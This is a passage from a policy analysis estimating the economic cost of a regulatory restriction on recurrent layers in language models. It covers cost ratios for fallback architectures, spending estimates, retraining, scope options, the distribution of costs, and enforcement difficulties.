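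Counting steps probably understates the cost of long texts. The same data imply that the group of steps with the longest texts accounted for at least 65 per cent of all tokens reread. Some steps that looked short also involved long texts whose cache the provider had lost. When a Claude step began with fewer than 1,000 cached tokens, the median new input was 78,000 tokens. However, these developers were the researchers and people around them, who may use agents more heavily than most customers.

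### Replacing the illustrative inputs

If a provider went back to full attention, the median step in this trace would cost roughly two to four times as much. A Llama-sized model with attention in every layer needs about twice as many operations as a three-to-one hybrid to read new tokens at the end of a 119,000-token text. For decoding, Moonshot measured a fourfold difference in throughput at 128,000 tokens. The illustrative ratio of 1.6 is therefore probably too low for medium texts. The ratio of 4 is somewhat high for the longest group, since most of that group's steps were below 256,000 tokens.

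The ratio for sparse attention depends on how much the replacement stores. If it compresses what it stores, as DeepSeek's method does, the ratio might be 1 or lower. If it keeps every key and value, as MiniMax's does, a provider short of memory might serve only a quarter as many users, so the ratio could approach 4. The illustrative 1.5 is a guess between these cases.

Storage matters more for agents than their running time suggests. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) analysed a day of records from three deployed agents and found that sessions spend far more time idle than running, while the provider still holds their state. In Zhu and colleagues' trace, waiting for a person took up 92 per cent of session time. Providers often deleted the cache during these waits. Reprocessing the lost text took about 3.8 times as much prefill as processing the new text. A fallback with a larger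 cache would fill storage sooner, so the provider would have to delete caches more often.

Short sliding windows cost about the same to run as recurrent layers, but they may lower quality. Amazon's *Priming* compared hybrids converted from the same Transformer. Those with recurrent layers scored at least 5.5 per cent higher on long-text tests than one with sliding windows, even when the windows used two to four times as much memory as the recurrent state. A crude way to price this loss is to assume that customers repeat each failed task until it succeeds. If the recurrent model succeeds 5.5 per cent more often, the window model needs 5.5 per cent more attempts, which gives a cost ratio of 1.055 on medium and very long texts. This estimate also assumes that test scores resemble success rates on real tasks and that customers notice the failures.

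The next table uses that ratio for windows and the earlier illustrative ratios for the other two fallbacks. The last row assumes that agents account for 76 per cent of cost and resemble those in the trace, and that all other requests are short.

| Workload | Short, medium and very long shares | Short windows | Good sparse attention | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative mix | 50%, 35%, 15% | 3% | 13% | 66% |
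| Coding agents | 11%, 44%, 45% | 5% | 29% | 161% |
| Three-quarters agents | 33%, 33%, 34% | 4% | 22% | 122% |

Including the data on agents nearly doubles the estimate for both sparse and full attention. But OpenRouter's 76 per cent is a share of tokens, and tokens reread from a cache cost much less than new ones. In addition, many agents do work other than coding and may process shorter texts.

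Customers could respond to a restriction by shortening their texts. Agent software already summarises the history when it gets too long. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) tested letting the model decide when and what to summarise. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, Kimi K3 took in 41 per cent fewer tokens in total than when the software decided, and scored 43 per cent instead of 41 on questions about US government finances. At a limit of 64,000, the saving fell to 11 per cent. The test had only 90 questions, and K3 did worse at larger limits when the researchers left out an instruction to wait until the context was nearly full. Still, shorter contexts would reduce what developers would lose from a restriction, because recurrence saves little at those lengths.

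### From percentages to dollars

No source gives total spending on inference. The nearest figure is in Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), which puts business spending on deploying AI at $177 billion for the year, more than four times the whole market a year before. This figure covers more than inference but excludes consumer spending, and Menlo is an investor in Anthropic.

Token counts provide a rough check. SaaStr's *Agents Just Passed Humans in Token Usage* puts OpenRouter's volume at 28 trillion tokens a week, or roughly 1 per cent of global inference. That implies about 12 quadrillion tokens a month worldwide, which is at least compatible with the 3.2 quadrillion that Google alone processed in May 2026, according to PitchBook's *Machine Economy Rising* (2026). The 55 billion tokens in the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded would have cost about $40,400 at list prices, or 73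 cents per million. At that price, the world's tokens would cost about $107 billion a year. The average price is probably lower, because those developers used expensive models, but volume has grown since SaaStr's estimate. A base of $100 billion a year is therefore a reasonable round number, and readers with a better estimate can scale the results.

Recurrent models' share of this money is much harder to estimate, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish their architectures. Aubakirova and colleagues found that open-weight models handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025. These models tend to be cheap, only some of them are recurrent, and OpenRouter's customers may use them more than other customers do. Recurrent models' share of spending might be around 5 per cent if none of the three companies uses recurrence, but it could be half if one or two of them do.

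Each range below runs from the illustrative mix to the mix with three-quarters agents.

| Recurrent models' share of spending | Short windows | Good sparse attention | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.1–0.2 billion | $0.6–1.1 billion | $3–6 billion |
| 50% | $1.4–1.9 billion | $6–11 billion | $33–61 billion |
| 100% | $3–4 billion | $13–22 billion | $66–122 billion |

Hardly any developer would choose full attention when the other two options are available, so a restriction would realistically cost about $0.1 billion to $22 billion a year. The recurrent share of spending accounts for a factor of 20 in that range, more than any other input.

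Even the larger percentages are modest compared with price changes in this market. Average model prices fell by 39 per cent in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026), though some of that fall may come from customers moving to cheaper models. If the cost of a given ability halved every year, a 13 per cent increase would undo about two months of cost reductions, and a 22 per cent increase about three and a half months.

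### Retraining and new software

A developer with a recurrent model would also have to replace it. K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, and training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Training on 30 trillion tokens, the size of Z.ai's latest collection, would therefore take 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. H100 chips at 40 per cent of their top speed would need about 13 million chip-hours. At an assumed $3 per hour, one training run would cost about $40 million. Failed experiments, reinforcement learning and staff could raise the total to several times that amount.

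Converting an existing model might be far cheaper. In *Priming*, Amazon turned Transformers into hybrids using less than 0.5 per cent of the original training tokens, which for this hypothetical run would cost about $200,000. A restriction would require converting hybrids into Transformers, which *Priming* does not test. This seems feasible because the queries, keys and values in attention layers have counterparts in recurrent layers. MiniMax's models got worse when it converted full-attention layers to sliding-window attention, but a hybrid would keep its full-attention layers, so replacing only the recurrent ones may do less damage.

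Removing recurrence from the software would probably be easier than adding it was, because every major serving program already supports attention and providers could drop the code that saves and restores recurrent states. MiniMax released three models with different kinds of attention or recurrence in 17 months. With about a year's notice, most developers could therefore leave recurrence out of their next model without a separate training run. An immediate ban would be much more disruptive because providers would have to withdraw models before replacements were ready.

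Developers would pay some of the training cost again with every new model. Moonshot estimates that an all-MLA model needs 1.16 times as much compute to match Kimi Linear, which would add about $6 million to a $40 million run. The small trial at Meta implies that full attention needs about 1.4 times as much, which would add roughly $17 million. A developer that used short attention windows instead might lose less, since Alibaba's window hybrid also did better than full attention. Inference could cost far more than these sums, because a popular model serves customers for months after a single training run.

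### Giving up future designs

Recurrent layers are improving quickly, so a restriction could cost developers more later than it does now. The leading hybrids do not yet use updates that track changes better, such as Complex KDA. Future designs might also remember exact details well enough to need far fewer attention layers. Developers would adopt only the designs that worked, so the freedom to try them has value even if most fail. Suppose a new recurrent design has a one in four chance of cutting inference costs by another 20 per cent. Prohibiting it would forgo an expected saving of 5 per cent of inference costs in the years after it became available, which is comparable to the cost of replacing today's recurrent layers with windowed attention.

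*How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) similarly points out that the benefits lost under a policy of never creating AI that could feel good or bad must count against that policy. It adds that even precautions with small downsides can add up to harm for beings who certainly matter. A rule on recurrence could limit this loss by exempting research or by expiring after a few years unless lawmakers renewed it. But a research exemption would let people create the same systems that the rule treats as a moral risk, only in smaller numbers.

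### The price of each scope

Under the narrow scope, which covers looped models and similar designs, developers would lose almost nothing if the restriction affected only research systems such as Huginn and Ouro. They could lose more if reports that OpenAI's Astra is looped are correct, because OpenAI would have to replace the loops with more layers or more written reasoning. If looped models accounted for a quarter of inference spending and their replacements cost 10 per cent more to run, total inference costs would rise by 2.5 per cent. The quarter and the 10 per cent are both guesses. Safety researchers might consider the extra written reasoning a benefit.

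The formula does not work for the broad scope because nothing could replace models that write token by token. The rule would also prohibit diffusion models.

| Scope | Main fallback | Annual cost per $100 billion of inference |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | More layers or more written reasoning | Near zero, or about $2.5 billion if a leading model is looped |
| Middle | Short windows or sparse attention | $0.1–22 billion |
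| Broad | None for text generation | Most of the value of the market |

The $177 billion that businesses spend gives only a rough sense of the loss under the broad scope. Chips, electricity and staff could move to other uses, which would reduce the loss, but many customers probably get more value from AI than they pay for it, which would increase the loss. Either way, the broad scope would cost at least several times as much as the middle one.

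### Who would pay

Providers would bear most of the cost at first, because they have already committed to a certain amount of computing power. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) describes a company that has large fixed commitments to cloud providers but whose customers can leave at any time. Whether Anthropic uses recurrence is unknown, but any provider in that position would have the same problem. If each token needed 13 per cent more computing time, the same machines would produce about 11 per cent fewer tokens. The provider would have to turn away work, rent more machines or accept longer delays.

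Customers would later pay part of the cost. With the illustrative sparse ratios, a company that runs coding agents all day could pay 29 per cent more, while someone who asks a chatbot short questions would pay nothing extra. How much a provider could pass on would depend on its competitors. DeepSeek and MiniMax would have no architecture to replace, so they could hold their prices and win customers from Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. Developers whose chips are short of memory, such as Z.ai, would lose more than others.

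If a rule in one country covered only the development of models, companies elsewhere could keep using recurrence and sell to customers in that country at lower prices. Saad observes in *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* that Western actors have more influence over Western developers than over Chinese ones. But most of the large, publicly known recurrent hybrids are Chinese, so a Western rule on development would miss many of the models it was meant to cover.

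A rule on use would reach foreign developers, because it could cover any model that a provider serves to customers in the country. They would then have to make a second version for that market or leave it. A small country would probably lose access to some models, while a large one might persuade developers to drop recurrence everywhere. Enforcement would still be difficult for open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own machines.

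An international rule would remove most of the competitive disadvantage, since every developer would face the same restriction. Its total cost would be higher because it would cover more spending, but it would give developers everywhere a reason to improve the substitutes. It would also prevent more of the restricted systems from being built. If only one country had a rule, some of the work would move abroad, so that country could bear much of the cost while the number of recurrent models in the world hardly changed.

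### Is recurrence a bottleneck?

Saad argues that developers may lose very little by avoiding a marker of moral status, even if the marker has a technical advantage. He compares the choice to picking between two types of cement that are nearly the same price for a skyscraper. One sets faster, but the schedule depends on contractors and city inspections, so using it doesn't finish the building any sooner.

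The comparison fits recurrence well for short conversations, where the memory a recurrent layer saves hardly matters. It fits less well for coding agents, because memory often limits how many sessions a machine can handle. Saad's argument therefore depends on whether another method can relieve that limit about as efficiently. DeepSeek's compressed cache is about a tenth the size of K3's, which suggests that compression can. But Z.ai added recurrence even though it already had sparse attention, presumably because the gain was more than negligible.

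Saad also considers an objection to his whole approach, that competition will push developers towards whatever increases capability most, regardless of moral markers. He replies that developers explore only a small part of the possible designs, and that the difficulty of switching can keep a worse design in use for a long time. His example is the software and hardware built around Transformers.

The recent history of recurrence supports him only in part. MiniMax went back to attention in 2025, partly because of existing tools, but within about a year three other developers had moved to mostly recurrent designs. The difficulty of switching slowed the adoption of recurrence but didn't prevent it. As more tools and chips are designed for a recurrent state, switching away from recurrence may also become harder, so a restriction would probably be less disruptive now than in five years.

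The objection is strongest against voluntary restraint. Moonshot could promise, as Saad suggests, to choose the design with fewer markers when all else is equal, and could keep that promise while still using recurrence, because recurrence saves several per cent on a large computing bill. A binding rule avoids this problem by taking the cheaper option away from every competitor it covers. Evidence from DeepSeek and MiniMax suggests that developers could then stay close to their present capabilities, so competition is a better reason to expect evasion of the rule than to expect large losses from it.

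A tax would limit developers' losses. In the illustrative mix, where good sparse attention costs 13 per cent more, a 13 per cent tax on the running costs of recurrent models would remove their advantage. Developers with good substitutes would switch, while those that gained much more from recurrence could keep it and pay the tax. Saad suggests that the tax might also depend on how widely a company deploys a model. He adds that if such measures slowed AI development, that might be desirable on safety grounds.

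### Relabelling and evasion

A developer would gain little by getting around the rule with linear-attention layers run in their parallel form, because that gives up the memory saving. A more likely form of evasion would be to merge old summaries and call the result cache compression, which would keep the saving.

Agent software is a harder case. When an agent replaces its history with a written summary, continues working and later summarises that summary, it carries a limited, blended memory forward in words. In the coding trace, 9.7 per cent of sessions included at least one such compression, and those sessions averaged 3.7 compressions each. The middle scope would allow this because it covers only layers inside a model. A company could therefore comply by moving some of the recurrence from the model into the text around it, though it would lose some accuracy. Whether that would reduce the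 chance of experience depends on the theory that motivates the rule, and the indicator of algorithmic recurrence is not enough to decide it.

Closed models would be the hardest to inspect. *When Should We Protect AI?* acknowledges that its framework needs architectural transparency that proprietary systems often lack, and that nobody has yet defined how to enforce it. Saad warns that developers with a financial incentive might make markers harder to detect. Enforcement would tend to fall on the developers of open-weight models, because they publish the most.

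Outside speed measurements would not reliably show whether a company runs a recurrent model. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude's median speed stayed near 50 to 54 tokens a second over most context lengths and fell to about 43 at around 740,000 tokens. Codex slowed from about 43 tokens a second to 29 by 185,000 tokens. A nearly flat curve like Claude's could come from a recurrent hybrid, sparse attention, or a provider giving long requests more hardware. To enforce the middle scope, a regulator would need legal access to the code and weights that a company actually runs, including after each update.
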